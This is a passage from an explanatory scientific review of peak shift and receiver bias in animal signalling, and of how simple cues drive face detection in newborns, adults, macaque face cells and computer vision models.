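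The likelihood ratio offers one explanation. A wavelength slightly shorter than 550 nm is less familiar to a bird, but the bird is also less likely to confuse it with the unrewarded light. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, developed this idea using signal detection theory and tested it on bumblebees with artificial flowers, some of which were unrewarding mimics of rewarding ones. When they changed how common the flowers were, how their colours varied and how much reward they gave, the bees came to prefer new colours that reduced the risk of visiting an unrewarding flower.

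The simple formulas above don't reproduce Hanson's results in detail. They give no peak when targets and non-targets have equal spreads. When non-targets have a wider spread, the formulas give a peak that moves further from the target's average as the two averages move apart, whereas Hanson's pigeons shifted most when the two lights were close together.

An older account, published by the psychologist Kenneth Spence in 1937, does better here. Spence proposed that reward creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weaker at similar ones. Lack of reward creates inhibition that spreads in the same way around the unrewarded stimulus, and the animal's response is the tendency minus the inhibition. Suppose that both curves are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 15 nanometres, and that the inhibition is 80 percent as strong as the tendency to respond. The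 peak response then moves by about 8.4 nanometres if the unrewarded light is at 555 nanometres, by 8.1 if it is at 560, by 5.2 at 570 and by 0.8 at 590. These settings are invented, but they put the shifts in the same order as in Hanson's groups.

Spence's account also explains why the peak shift should disappear when there are unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one: the two hills of inhibition push the peak in opposite directions. *When time matters* cites a study of people that found no peak shift in this case. The face detector for which non-faces vary widely is partly similar, since some non-faces have higher eye values than faces and others have lower ones.

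But Spence's account fails in other experiments. In 1991 Thomas and colleagues showed people a series of 11 lights of increasing intensity. People who had learned to respond to the second light but not the fourth later responded most to lights brighter than the second, so their peak had moved towards the unrewarded light. Thomas and colleagues argued that people judge each stimulus against the average of all those they have seen, called the *adaptation level*. The later tests included many brighter lights, which raised both that average and the preferred value.

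*A step to the left and a jump to the right* reports a similar test with 24 students, who saw squares for 11 different lengths of time. After they learned to respond to the tenth duration but not to the eighth, their responses centred on 9.09, a shift toward the eighth. Adaptation-level theory predicted a shift in that direction, but a larger one, to 7.98. The theory also fits Hanson's pigeon results poorly. If the test colours averaged 550 nanometres, it would predict a shift of half the distance between the two training lights, which is 2.5 nanometres for the closest pair and 20 for the furthest. Hanson found larger shifts when the lights were closer together.

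Peak shift also depends on the animal or person treating the stimuli as points on a scale. It disappeared in a separate group of participants who were told to treat angled lines as the hands of a clock. Pigeons that had learned to tell a short interval from a long one responded at a high rate to all intervals closer to the rewarded one and at a low rate to the rest. They seemed to have sorted the intervals into two categories, which would have given them no reason to prefer an extreme example of either.

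Despite these exceptions, the effect is widespread. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found no difference in principle between peak shift and responses to supernormal stimuli. The patterns were much the same whether animals had learned or inherited their responses.

The way the stimulus changed mattered more. Changing the wavelength alters the kind of light reaching the eye but can leave the amount the same. With changes like this, animals responded most to a stimulus close to the familiar one, and not much more strongly than to the familiar one itself. When the stimulus became more intense, such as brighter or louder, responses often kept rising, and some new stimuli produced far stronger responses than familiar ones. The limited and unlimited scores in the face example follow roughly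 these two patterns, but this doesn't show that animals calculate likelihood ratios.

### Hidden preferences in simple networks

Biologists have used this kind of bias to explain extravagant signals such as very long tails. A *receiver bias* is a tendency in the animal that receives a signal to respond more strongly to some forms of it than to others. The bias is a *hidden preference* if it concerns forms the animal has not yet encountered. If a mutation produces a new form that females prefer, a male with that form attracts more females, even if he is no healthier than his rivals.

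The biologists Enquist and Arak explored the idea in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), using small neural networks as imitation females. The input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response, according to India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*. Enquist and Arak concluded that any recognition system inevitably has biases, and that these might be enough to explain exaggerated male traits.

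Exaggerated signals might instead spread because receivers learn them faster. Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *The evolution of signal form*, argue that faster learning alone can't explain this if the signal is a burden to the sender. A male with a more memorable signal would teach females to recognise all males, including rivals without that burden. He would gain an advantage only if those rivals were his relatives, or if he met the same female repeatedly. Receiver bias avoids this problem because the female favours the male with the exaggerated signal. Kamo and colleagues supported the argument with simulations in which signals and network receivers evolved together.

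In 1995 the biologists Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected that such networks were too simple to support general claims about perception. The models had few units and often handled only one dimension, such as length, whereas a real animal recognises a mate from many angles and distances. Dawkins and Guilford argued that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals did not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses in animals. They did not object to larger networks that reproduce known properties of real visual systems.

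They also doubted a related model, which Enquist and Arak (1994) had used to try to explain why so many animal signals are symmetrical. The model was a network with a grid of 49 simulated light-sensitive cells, and it learned to recognise a small coloured pattern in different positions and orientations. The patterns evolved along with the network and became bright and symmetrical. Enquist and Arak concluded that symmetry might be a by-product of having to recognise an object from different viewpoints.

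Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, repeated the simulation 20 times and also obtained symmetrical patterns. But the original model turned the patterns only in steps of 90 degrees, although real objects can appear at any angle. When Bullock and Cliff used steps of 22.5 degrees, the patterns became more uniform, tending towards a single bold colour. Even patterns that started out perfectly symmetrical lost their complex structure. The hidden preference had been for uniformity, because a plain square of colour changes least when turned.

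The bright colours may also have been partly an accident. Each colour value had to stay between 0 and 1, and the program reset any value that mutated past a limit to that limit. Bullock and Cliff point out that this makes values near the limits change less often, which could help bright colours persist.

These results support a narrower version of Dawkins and Guilford's objection. Recognition systems may always have some biases, but a simple model can't show which ones a particular animal has. A bias in one activity also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, simulated the evolution of networks that chose both food and mates by colour. When she selected for food and mate preferences separately, they evolved independently. When she selected only for a food preference, the networks also came to favour mates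 of a similar colour, but the effect was small and inconsistent.

### Chickens that shape a signal

Real animals can replace the imitation females. Forkman and Enquist (2000), in *A method for simulating signal evolution using real animals*, showed hens patterns on a computer screen, some of which brought a reward. The rewarded patterns varied, and they changed over time according to which ones the hens chose. In one experiment, the rewarded patterns gradually became more different from the unrewarded one. A second experiment was less conclusive, partly because the responses were near the highest or lowest levels it could measure.

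In *Testing the receiver bias hypothesis empirically with ‘virtual evolution’* (2005), Jansson and Enquist extended the method over several generations of signals. A chicken pecked at signals on a touch-sensitive screen, and the next chicken saw a signal that had changed in the direction the first chicken preferred. Jansson and Enquist did this separately for length, intensity and area. All three became exaggerated well beyond what the chickens needed to tell the rewarded signal from the unrewarded one.

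The experiments show that real birds, and not only simple networks, can acquire biases while learning a simple distinction, and that these biases can make signals more exaggerated. But the conditions favoured exaggeration, because the signals on the screen had no drawbacks, whereas a long tail can slow a bird down and a bright one can attract predators. The experiments also do not show how often this process has shaped signals in nature.

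Predators may also be biased towards exaggerated signals. *Biased generalization of salient traits drives the evolution of warning signals* used chickens as predators that had to learn which prey were worth eating. The more noticeable the difference between the two kinds of prey, the stronger the chickens' bias towards exaggerated versions of it. This could help explain why some features of unpleasant-tasting prey become warning signals and others don't.

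In *Chickens prefer beautiful humans* (2002), researchers trained chickens to respond to an average female human face but not to an average male one, or the other way round. The chickens' preferences among other faces then agreed with university students' judgments of attractiveness. The paper suggests that human preferences come from general properties of nervous systems rather than from adaptations for judging faces.

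That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment does show that simple discrimination learning is enough to produce a similar order of preference, since chickens have no reason to have evolved preferences about human partners. But people could have the same order of preference for another reason, for example if exaggerated male or female features also indicated something useful about a partner.

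### How many chucks are enough?

The túngara frog, *Physalaemus pustulosus*, shows how an open-ended preference can have less and less effect. A male's call is a long whine, to which he can add short sounds called chucks.

In experiments in Panama, females preferred the calls with the most chucks but judged the difference by proportion (UT News, *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males*, 2011). This is an example of Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference an animal can notice is roughly proportional to the size of what it is comparing. A second chuck doubles the number, but a sixth raises it by only 20 percent. A male with five chucks therefore gains much less from adding another than a male with one.

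Exaggeration can stop even if females still prefer more chucks. Suppose that a call's attractiveness is the natural logarithm of its number of chucks and that each chuck does the male 0.25 units of harm on the same scale. A fourth chuck adds 0.29 to the call's attractiveness, which outweighs the harm, but a fifth adds only 0.22, so he should stop at four.

Researchers don't know how a female's brain produces the preference. She recognizes only a fairly narrow range of sounds as her own species' call, but a much wider range can make that call more attractive. A natural chuck adds high frequencies to the call, yet an artificial chuck with only low frequencies also makes it more attractive. Findings like this led one group to propose that females simply add up the sound energy in a call.

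Female frogs' behaviour clearly shows that they prefer a whine with chucks to a whine alone. *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* tested whether the brain also responds more strongly to the preferred call. The researchers looked at eleven brain regions that react to the species' calls and measured the activity of *egr-1*, a gene that becomes more active when nerve cells respond to sound. None of the regions responded more to a whine with chucks than to a whine alone. The frogs had listened for 30 minutes, which may have raised the gene's activity to its maximum for both calls, but the experiment did not find a detector in the brain that favours the call with chucks.

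## How little makes a face: templates, newborns and illusory faces

In almost every human face, the eyes and mouth are darker than the skin around them, and the eyes sit side by side above the mouth. Early face-detection programs used little more than this coarse pattern of light and dark, and newborn babies turn towards simple drawings that have it. Adults also see faces in many objects that share it.

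### Twelve comparisons of brightness

In the 1990s the vision scientist Pawan Sinha designed a face detector called the *ratio template*. It divides a face into regions, such as the forehead, eyes, nose, cheeks and mouth, and compares their brightness. Schnell, Vinken and Op de Beeck (2023), in *The importance of contrast features in rat vision*, describe it as a set of twelve conditions. To apply it, a program

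1. places the template over one patch of the picture,
2. averages the brightness within each region,
3. compares the regions in twelve fixed pairs, checking for example that the left eye is darker than the forehead,
4. reports a face if all twelve comparisons come out as expected, and
5. moves on to patches of other positions and sizes.

The template ignores how much darker one region is than another, so changes in lighting have little effect on it. Suppose a forehead reflects 60 percent of the light and an eye region reflects 30 percent. In a dim room with 100 units of light, their brightnesses are 60 and 30. In sunlight with 10,000 units, they are 6,000 and 3,000. The difference is a hundred times larger, but the eye region is still darker. Uneven light doesn't easily reverse the order either, because the eye region would have to receive more than twice as much light as the forehead. Light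 from above makes a reversal even less likely, since it leaves the eye sockets in shadow. Strong light from below can reverse the order, and Schnell and colleagues note that the template can then fail.

The template also accepts some patches that aren't faces. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, about one random patch in 4,096 would pass all twelve, and a program that checked 100,000 patches in a photograph would report about 24 false faces. These figures are rough, because the comparisons aren't independent. An eye region that is darker than the forehead is probably darker than the cheek too.

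Schnell and colleagues tested whether rats use the same comparisons. They trained ten rats to choose pictures of faces over other pictures, then showed them new pairs. When the face met all twelve conditions and the other picture met only one, the rats chose the face about 53 percent of the time. When the face met six conditions and the other picture met all twelve, they chose the face about 45 percent of the time. Averaged over all the new pairs, the rats did no better than chance, although they had learned the training pictures well. The order of light and dark had a small effect on their choices, but they must have solved the original task largely in some other way, perhaps by remembering the pictures.

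### Rectangles in a cascade

In 2001 the computer scientists Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that was fast enough for digital cameras. 't Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser (2011), in *Faces in Places*, explain that it uses rectangular filters. Each filter adds up the brightness in one area and subtracts the brightness in a neighbouring area. The simplest filter responds to a dark band between two bright ones, such as the eyes between the forehead and the cheeks.

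The program calculates these sums quickly because it first builds a table called an integral image. Each entry in the table is the total brightness of the pixels above and to the left of one point. To find the total inside any rectangle, the program takes the entry for the bottom right corner, subtracts the entries for the top right and bottom left corners, and adds back the entry for the top left corner, because it has subtracted the pixels in that area twice. A large rectangle therefore takes no longer than a small one.

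Viola and Jones used a training procedure to select the filters from a very large number of candidates, according to how well they separated example faces from other pictures. The program applies these filters in a series of stages called a *cascade*. An early stage uses only a few filters and discards patches that are clearly not faces. The remaining patches go on to later stages, which use more filters.

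Suppose each stage keeps 99 percent of the faces and half of the other patches that reach it. After ten stages, about 90 percent of the faces remain, but only about one in a thousand of the other patches. On average, the program rejects a patch without a face after about two stages, so it spends little time on most of the picture.

Since the 2010s, engineers have mostly replaced both detectors with neural networks such as RetinaFace, which find faces in many more poses and conditions. But nobody can tell which cues these networks use just by inspecting them.

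### CONSPEC and CONLERN

A one-month-old baby sees little more of a face than its outline and some vague dark areas around the eyes and mouth. Any cue that attracts a newborn to faces must therefore be about as coarse as the cues used by early face detectors.

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, proposed that babies are born with a mechanism that contains rough information about how the parts of a face are arranged. They called it *CONSPEC*, from "conspecific", a member of the same species. This information might be no more than three dark blobs in the positions of two eyes and a mouth. CONSPEC makes the baby turn towards faces, and a separate mechanism, *CONLERN*, learns what faces look like. CONLERN could be an ordinary learning system, not specialised for faces, that is exposed to many of them because CONSPEC keeps directing the baby's gaze there.

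Morton and Johnson wanted to explain conflicting results. In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu had reported that babies with a median age of nine minutes followed a moving drawing of a face further than a scrambled face or a blank head. Other researchers had found no preference for faces at one month but a clear one at two months. If babies simply learned to like faces, the preference should not disappear after birth and then return.

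Johnson, Morton and others repeated the 1975 experiment with 24 newborns, 37 minutes old on average. An experimenter who didn't know which pattern was on each head-shaped card moved the cards slowly to one side of the baby. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank head through 21. Most of the increase over the blank head therefore came from having some pattern, which added 19 degrees, while putting the features in the right places added another 8.

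The same group then gave older babies two kinds of test. In one, the babies looked at stationary patterns for as long as they liked. Five-week-olds had no preference, ten-week-olds looked longest at the face, and most 19-week-olds looked at the face less than at the other patterns. In the other test, the babies sat in a slowly rotating chair and had to turn their heads and eyes to keep a pattern in view. The five-week-olds followed the face furthest, while the older babies followed all the patterns about equally.

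A single mechanism would not easily explain these results, because the younger babies preferred the face only in the chair and the ten-week-olds preferred it only in the looking test. Morton and Johnson concluded that CONSPEC controls turning towards things at the edge of vision and fades in the second month, while CONLERN controls looking and takes effect by about two months. They suggested that CONSPEC depends on structures deep in the brain, and CONLERN on the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

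Later research has also found that the preference is weak between one and three months of age. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies of static pictures have found no preference for faces at that age, but a consistent one after three and a half months. However, very young babies vary so much in alertness that researchers could easily miss a weak preference.

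The early experiments did not fully replicate one another. Maurer and Young (1983) found that newborns' eyes followed a face further than a badly scrambled one, but not further than a moderately scrambled one, and they did not find the difference in head turning that the 1975 study had reported. Johnson, Morton and others tested 41 more newborns and again found a difference only in eye movements. The babies followed a drawn face further than three squares arranged like an upside-down face, but they followed three squares arranged like an upright face no further than the upside-down ones. This supports some inborn sensitivity to faces, but it doesn't show that three blobs are enough of a cue.

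Kleiner (1987) tested whether babies look at faces only because they look at whatever their immature eyes see best, such as large shapes with strong contrast. The study included 48 babies who were less than two days old on average. Mathematically, any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. Kleiner made a picture with stripes of the same strength as those in a drawn face, but shifted them so that the face disappeared. If only the strength of the stripes mattered, the babies should have looked at both pictures equally, but they spent 69 percent of their looking time on the face.

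How well newborns can see a pattern still matters a great deal. Morton and Johnson report that newborns turned far more towards a checkerboard designed to suit their eyesight than towards a drawn face. A highly visible pattern can therefore outweigh the bias towards faces, but a baby will rarely see such a pattern in a home or hospital.

### Dark features on a lighter face

Sinha's template requires the eyes to be darker than the skin around them. Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, tested whether newborns need this contrast too. They analysed results from 105 babies between 13 hours and seven days old. They left out another 44, mostly because these babies did not finish the test or looked almost entirely to one side.

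Each baby saw two pictures side by side on screens 30 centimetres away, and the researchers measured how long the baby looked at each. Between 12 and 17 babies saw each pair.

| Pair of pictures | Which did babies look at longer? |
|---|---|
| Three black squares on a white head, upright or inverted | Upright |
| Three white squares on a black head, upright or inverted | No reliable difference |
| The same white squares and black head on a grey background | No reliable difference |
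| White squares with small black squares inside them, on a black head | Upright |
| Photograph of a face with its features upright or inverted | Upright (15 of 16 babies) |
| Negative of the same photograph | No reliable difference (9 of 15 preferred upright) |
| Face lit from above or from below | Lit from above |

The preference for the upright black squares was not strong, and a difference of that size would occur by chance nearly 5 times in 100. The photographs gave a much clearer result. Farroni and colleagues concluded that newborns prefer an upright face only if it has dark areas on a lighter surface. This preference could help them find faces lit from above, which have shadows around the eyes. It could also help them find someone who is looking at them, because an eye has a dark centre surrounded by white.

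The review *Face perception and processing in early infancy* argues that the missing preference for white squares is not conclusive. Reversing the contrast might make it harder for a newborn to tell the upright and inverted patterns apart, or to tell features from background. The small black squares partly answer this objection, because they restored the preference even though the head was still black, so the babies were able to examine a dark head. But they also added edges and contrast, which could have made the patterns easier to tell apart.

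### Four explanations for the newborn preference

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations:

- Babies have an inborn template for the arrangement of a face, as Morton and Johnson suggested.
- Babies prefer any "top-heavy" pattern, meaning one with more elements in its upper half. *Face Processing in Early Development* links this to greater sensitivity in the part of the retina that sees the upper half of the scene. It cites an experiment in which newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not they were faces.
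- Babies look for eyes. Farroni and colleagues cite evidence that newborns prefer open eyes to closed ones, and a direct gaze to an averted one.
- Babies learn what faces look like within minutes or hours of birth.

The first two can be hard to separate. If few other things around a baby are top-heavy, top-heaviness is a good proxy for a face, and a preference for it will direct the baby to faces about as well as a template would. But that preference alone doesn't explain Farroni and colleagues' results, because the white squares were just as top-heavy as the black ones.

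An attraction to eyes can't be the whole explanation either, because an inverted pattern of three black squares contains the same dark spots as an upright one. A baby that prefers the upright pattern must also be sensitive to where the spots are, and adding that sensitivity makes the explanation quite similar to a template.

Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019), in *A cortical route for face-like pattern processing in human newborns*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old while simple patterns appeared and disappeared 0.8 times a second. They measured how strongly brain activity followed this rhythm, and found that it did so more strongly for upright face-like patterns than for inverted ones. The activity seemed to come from much the same areas of cortex that process faces in adults.

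This result counts against Morton and Johnson's view that the cortex plays little part in newborns' response to faces. It doesn't rule out a role for deeper structures, because scalp electrodes pick up their activity poorly. The difference between upright and inverted patterns could reflect either a face template or a preference for top-heavy patterns. The babies had also been seeing faces for at least a day, so they could have learned something about them. In *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026) describe the findings of earlier brain studies at this age as mixed, especially when pictures appear very briefly.

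Fetuses offer a better test of whether the response to faces is learned, because they have never seen a face. In *At First Sight*, Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025) projected three dots of light through the mother's abdomen at about 26, 31 and 37 weeks of pregnancy and used ultrasound to track the lenses in the fetus's eyes. At every age, the lenses moved more when the dots were arranged like two eyes above a mouth than when the pattern was upside down. Reid and colleagues (2017) had already found that fetuses in the last third of pregnancy turned their heads more towards face-like lights.

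If these results are right, the bias doesn't require experience of faces. But the results don't show that the bias is specific to faces. Poles, Ronga and Garbarini (2025), in a summary also titled *At First Sight*, acknowledge that they did not compare the face-like dots with other top-heavy patterns. More lens movement also isn't quite the same as looking towards something, and the mother's tissue scatters light, so the fetus may have seen blurred dots.

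The dots were made of light, so they were presumably brighter than their surroundings, yet the newborns in Farroni and colleagues' study had no preference for bright squares on a dark head. Either the bias changes around birth, or one of the two experiments doesn't measure what it seems to.

In *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026) showed White babies two to five days old the faces of adults and of other newborns. The babies strongly preferred the adults when the faces were White and upright, but not when they were Chinese or upside down. Both kinds of face have eyes and the same basic arrangement, so a simple template would not explain the preference for adults. If the babies had been responding to some feature of adult eyes, they should have preferred the Chinese adults too. Damon and colleagues conclude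 that the babies preferred the kind of face they had seen most.

The study had only 21 to 23 babies in each group, and finding a preference in one group but not in another doesn't by itself prove that the groups differ. It also tested which faces babies prefer, not why they prefer faces to other things. An inborn bias could direct a baby's gaze to faces from the start, and learning could determine which faces the baby prefers a few days later.

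Babies can apparently start learning faces within hours of birth. In *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, researchers showed newborns a woman's face for one minute, then showed it again among new faces. The babies' brains responded differently to the familiar face than to the new ones. The researchers could analyse data from only 11 of the 23 babies, who were about five hours old on average. If the finding holds, CONLERN, or something like it, is working long before two months.

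Rapid learning still seems unlikely to explain the whole preference. Morton and Johnson found that the preference did not increase with age among the 41 newborns, and the delivery staff in the 1975 study had worn partial face masks. Together with the fetal results, these findings suggest that a coarse bias is present before birth and that learning begins soon afterwards. It remains uncertain whether the bias is a template for faces or a less specific preference for certain dark, top-heavy patterns.

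### What false faces reveal

Traces of the newborn's bias may last into adulthood. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* describes theories in which these traces help adults detect faces quickly. Researchers can use illusory faces to study the cues adults use, because illusory faces provide some of those cues without a real face.

't Hart and colleagues tested whether people make the same mistakes as the Viola-Jones face detector. They took three kinds of image from videos of everyday scenes: real faces that the detector had found, false alarms, and similar areas that it had correctly rejected. Eight people saw pairs of these images for 20 milliseconds and had to look towards the face. When neither image contained a face, they chose the false alarm 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. All eight people showed the effect. False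 alarms also made real faces harder to find. People chose the real face 72.9 percent of the time when it was paired with a false alarm, compared with 77.4 percent when it was paired with a rejected image.

Turning a false alarm on its side made people choose it less often, so its arrangement mattered. Colour helped people pick out the real faces but did not remove the effect of turning the images. People and the program therefore seem to use some of the same simple cues, although the overlap is small. With more time to look, nobody would have mistaken any of the false alarms for a real face.

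Eight other people responded by pressing a button and chose the false alarms 51.8 percent of the time, which was not reliably above chance. 't Hart and colleagues suggest that only rapid eye movements depend on these simple cues. But the button-pressers varied much more from person to person, and their results are compatible with an average from about 46 to 57 percent, which includes the 55.5 percent found with eye movements. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the two kinds of response differ.

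Eight people found more than 1,000 faces in Paras and Webster's symmetrical random patterns, stacked along the centre line. Nearly all were upright. The eyes were usually darker than their surroundings, but the nose and mouth could be either lighter or darker.

In another experiment, Paras and Webster found that symmetry in colour alone contributed little. They reversed light and dark on one side of each pattern, so that a dark spot on the left had a light spot opposite it. People found faces all over the picture, wherever there were suitable dark spots for eyes. If symmetry had been essential, they should still have put the eyes at matching points on either side of the centre.

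Upright arrangement and dark eyes matter here, as they do for newborns. The adults' template, if they have one, is very loose. Only 21 percent of the faces they saw looked human, while 44 percent looked like other mammals and 16 percent like monsters. The distance between the eyes was on average about five times the distance from the eyes down to the nose, a far higher ratio than in a human face. However, Paras and Webster had told people to search for faces, and people might see fewer when they aren't looking for any.

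People also don't necessarily respond to something that looks like a face in all the ways they respond to a real one. The dark spots that didn't produce the N170 brain response also didn't make random patterns easier to remember or lead people to scan the patterns as they would a face. These tests involved only seven and four people, so they could have missed modest effects.

If so little is enough, why don't people see faces everywhere? Hamilton and colleagues answered with a simple model. Suppose that a detector looks for two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region. Every region must contain exactly one feature of the right type and none of the three wrong types. If each type of feature occurs at random at an average rate of λ per region, the probability of finding a face is

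P = λ⁴ × exp(−16λ)

The first factor is λ⁴ because all four features must be present, and the second is the probability that nothing extra spoils the arrangement. The overall probability is highest when λ is 1/4, at about 7 in 100,000. If λ is 0.05, the patterns are usually too empty and the overall probability drops to about 3 in a million. If λ is 1, they are usually too cluttered and it drops to about 1 in 10 million.

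The model predicts that people will see the most faces in patterns of medium complexity. Hamilton and colleagues confirmed this by showing people random patterns that ranged from smooth blobs to fine grain. Face detectors they had trained further also detected the most faces at medium complexity. The peak doesn't prove that people use four separate features, because a second model, which compares the whole picture with a template, also predicts a peak.

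### Do machines see the same false faces?

RetinaFace, a face detector trained on human faces, got better at finding illusory faces after further training on animal faces. Hamilton and colleagues report that this training closed about half of the gap between a detector trained only on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. Their figures support this for only one of the two versions of RetinaFace they tested. That version's average precision rose from 3.6 to 15.4 percent after training on animal faces, compared with 27.1 percent after training on illusory faces. In the other version, training on animal faces closed a little under 30 percent of the gap.

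People may see so many faces in things partly because they also need to notice animals. Training on pictures of animals helped much more than training on blurred or otherwise damaged pictures of human faces.

Chen and colleagues tested YOLOv8, a general-purpose vision program that finds people and common objects. It mistakenly reported a person in 6.5 percent of a set of face-like regions and in 6.25 percent of background areas from the same photographs, so the illusory faces had almost no effect on its answers.

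One version of CLIP, a program that matches pictures with descriptions, chose "a human face" for 19 percent of the intact regions and 86 percent of the regions whose tiles the researchers had shuffled. The arrangement that makes people see a face made this version less likely to choose that description. SmolVLM, a small program that answers questions about pictures, rarely answered "human", but did so more often for intact regions (4.8 percent) than for shuffled ones (0.2 percent), and never for the plain patches.

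As with Qwen2-VL, the wording of the question affected LLaVA-1.5's answers. When the question listed only the category names, the model answered "human" for 11 percent of the intact regions and 12 percent of the plain patches, so its apparent preference for face-like regions disappeared.

### Face units without any training

Some sensitivity to faces can arise without evolution or learning. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, random weights instead of training it. They then recorded the responses of the 43,264 units in the last of its five feature-detecting layers.

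On average, about 250 units responded more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. At Baek and colleagues' statistical threshold, chance would produce at most about 43. The units also responded more to faces when tested with pictures that had not been used to select them, and they responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones. Very few such units appeared in the network's first two layers, so combining simple responses over several layers seems important.

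Baek and colleagues then used the units to detect faces. A simple classifier given the responses of 465 face units did nearly as well as one given the responses of the whole layer. The untrained network's random weights produced useful signals, but detecting faces from them still required training the classifier on labelled examples of faces and other things.

Training the network itself could strengthen or weaken the preference for faces. When Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on pictures without recognisable faces, its face units became less selective. The same happened with a standard image collection that contained faces but had no face category. When they added a set of face pictures, the units became more selective, though there were fewer face units than before training.

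Other categories also had units of their own. In one untrained network, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. Baek and colleagues also found units for 39 of the 1,000 categories in the standard collection, including a flower called the gazania. Categories tended to have more units when their members produced responses that were similar to one another and different from those to other categories. Things with a simple layout, such as faces, may therefore tend to have more units.

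The newborn's bias might instead come from how the brain's layers are wired, which could make some cells prefer faces without an evolved template. However, AlexNet is only a rough model of a brain, since it applies identical filters at every position in a picture. There is also nothing in the random network that would make it treat faces differently from horns. A newborn does turn towards faces, so even if face-sensitive cells can arise by accident, something else must connect them to the baby's eye movements.

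## Brain cells for faces that respond to a single eye

Researchers can't tell from a newborn's eye movements which brain cells guide those movements, but in monkeys they can record from individual cells and small groups of cells. Some of these fire much more for faces than for anything else. Many of them respond mainly to one part of the face, often an eye, although they seem at first to detect whole faces.

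### Face cells and face patches

A *face-selective cell*, or face cell, responds more strongly to faces than to other pictures. In macaques, these cells cluster in *face patches*, areas a few millimetres across in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that supports object recognition. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* reports six patches in each half of the brain. Researchers usually locate them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and then insert electrodes. The posterior patch, at the back, responds slightly earlier than the middle and anterior patches, so it is probably an earlier stage of processing.

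A common score for a cell is the face selectivity index:

index = (F − N) / (F + N)

F is the average response to faces and N the average response to other pictures, both measured above the cell's resting rate. If a cell fires 20 extra times a second for faces and 10 for other pictures, its index is (20 − 10) / (20 + 10), or 1/3. Researchers often count a cell as face-selective if its index is above 1/3, meaning it responds more than twice as strongly to faces as to other pictures. Issa and DiCarlo found that 83 percent of their recording sites in the posterior patch passed this test.

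The non-face pictures showed objects, indoor scenes and bodies without heads, so a cell that fired at any eye could score as highly as one that responded only to complete faces.

### One eye in an outline

Issa and DiCarlo recorded from the posterior patch in two macaques to find out which part of a face the cells responded to. Each electrode picked up several neighbouring cells at once, so their results mostly describe recording sites rather than single cells. While the monkey looked at a central spot, a soft-edged window jumped to a random position on a hidden photograph of a monkey's face every 47 milliseconds, uncovering about a sixteenth of the face at a time. From at least 1,000 jumps, Issa and DiCarlo calculated how much each part of the photograph contributed to the firing 60 to 100 milliseconds after it was uncovered.

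At 108 of the 111 sites, the most effective region was centred in the same upper quarter of the picture, which contained one eye. This eye was on the side opposite the electrodes, because each half of the brain mainly receives the opposite half of the visual scene. When Issa and DiCarlo moved the photograph sideways so that the other eye fell in that half, the cells responded to the other eye instead. The preferred position was about where an eye would be if the monkey looked at another monkey's nose from a metre away.

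The eye region still contributed most when Issa and DiCarlo evened out the contrast across the face, turned the photograph into a simple cartoon, or swapped light and dark, although these changes weakened the responses. The strong contrast of eyes therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the result. When the face was upside down, the cells responded to the upturned nose, perhaps because a nostril is also dark and round.

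Because small fragments can't show how the parts of a face work together, Issa and DiCarlo put every combination of two eyes, a nose and a mouth inside the outline of a face. The cells responded nearly as strongly to the outline with only the preferred eye as to the whole face. The eye didn't have to be in its normal place, as long as it fell in the correct part of the monkey's view. The cells responded as strongly to a cyclops with one central eye and no other features as to a normal face.

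When the preferred eye was missing from a face, the early response was very weak and began about 10 milliseconds later, although people still see a face in such a picture. Covering other parts of the face did not delay the response.

During the first 40 milliseconds of the response, the firing for a combination of parts was close to the sum of the firing for each part alone, with a correlation of 0.95 after correction for random variation. In the next 40 milliseconds, the correlation fell to 0.59, other parts of the face contributed more, and the whole face produced less firing than the sum of its parts. The early response therefore resembles the imaginary face detector that adds up one strong cue and many weak ones.

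An eye in an outline is a sufficient cue for this early response, and the eye itself is close to being a dominant cue. Neither experiment shows that an eye produces a stronger response than a whole face, since the responses were about equal. The evidence for dominance is also less clear in individual cells. Covering the preferred eye reduced their responses only slightly, and Issa and DiCarlo had to cover both eyes to reduce them strongly. All the tests with face parts used the same monkey's face, so they don't show how much the effect varies between faces.

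### Contrast and exaggeration in the middle patch

The middle patch also responds strongly to eyes. When Issa and DiCarlo repeated the moving-window test there, 87 of 109 sites preferred the quarter of the face with the eye on the opposite side.

The responses of cells in this patch also depend on which parts of a face are lighter than others. *What Makes a Cell Face Selective?* tested this with its randomly changing collage of a face, whose 11 parts form 55 pairs. Raman and Hosoya (2020) report in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* that most of the preferences involved the eyes or nose. A cell might respond more when the nose was lighter than the left eye, for example. For a given pair, different cells usually preferred the same order, and these orders matched those used by face-detection programs such as the simple ratio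 template.

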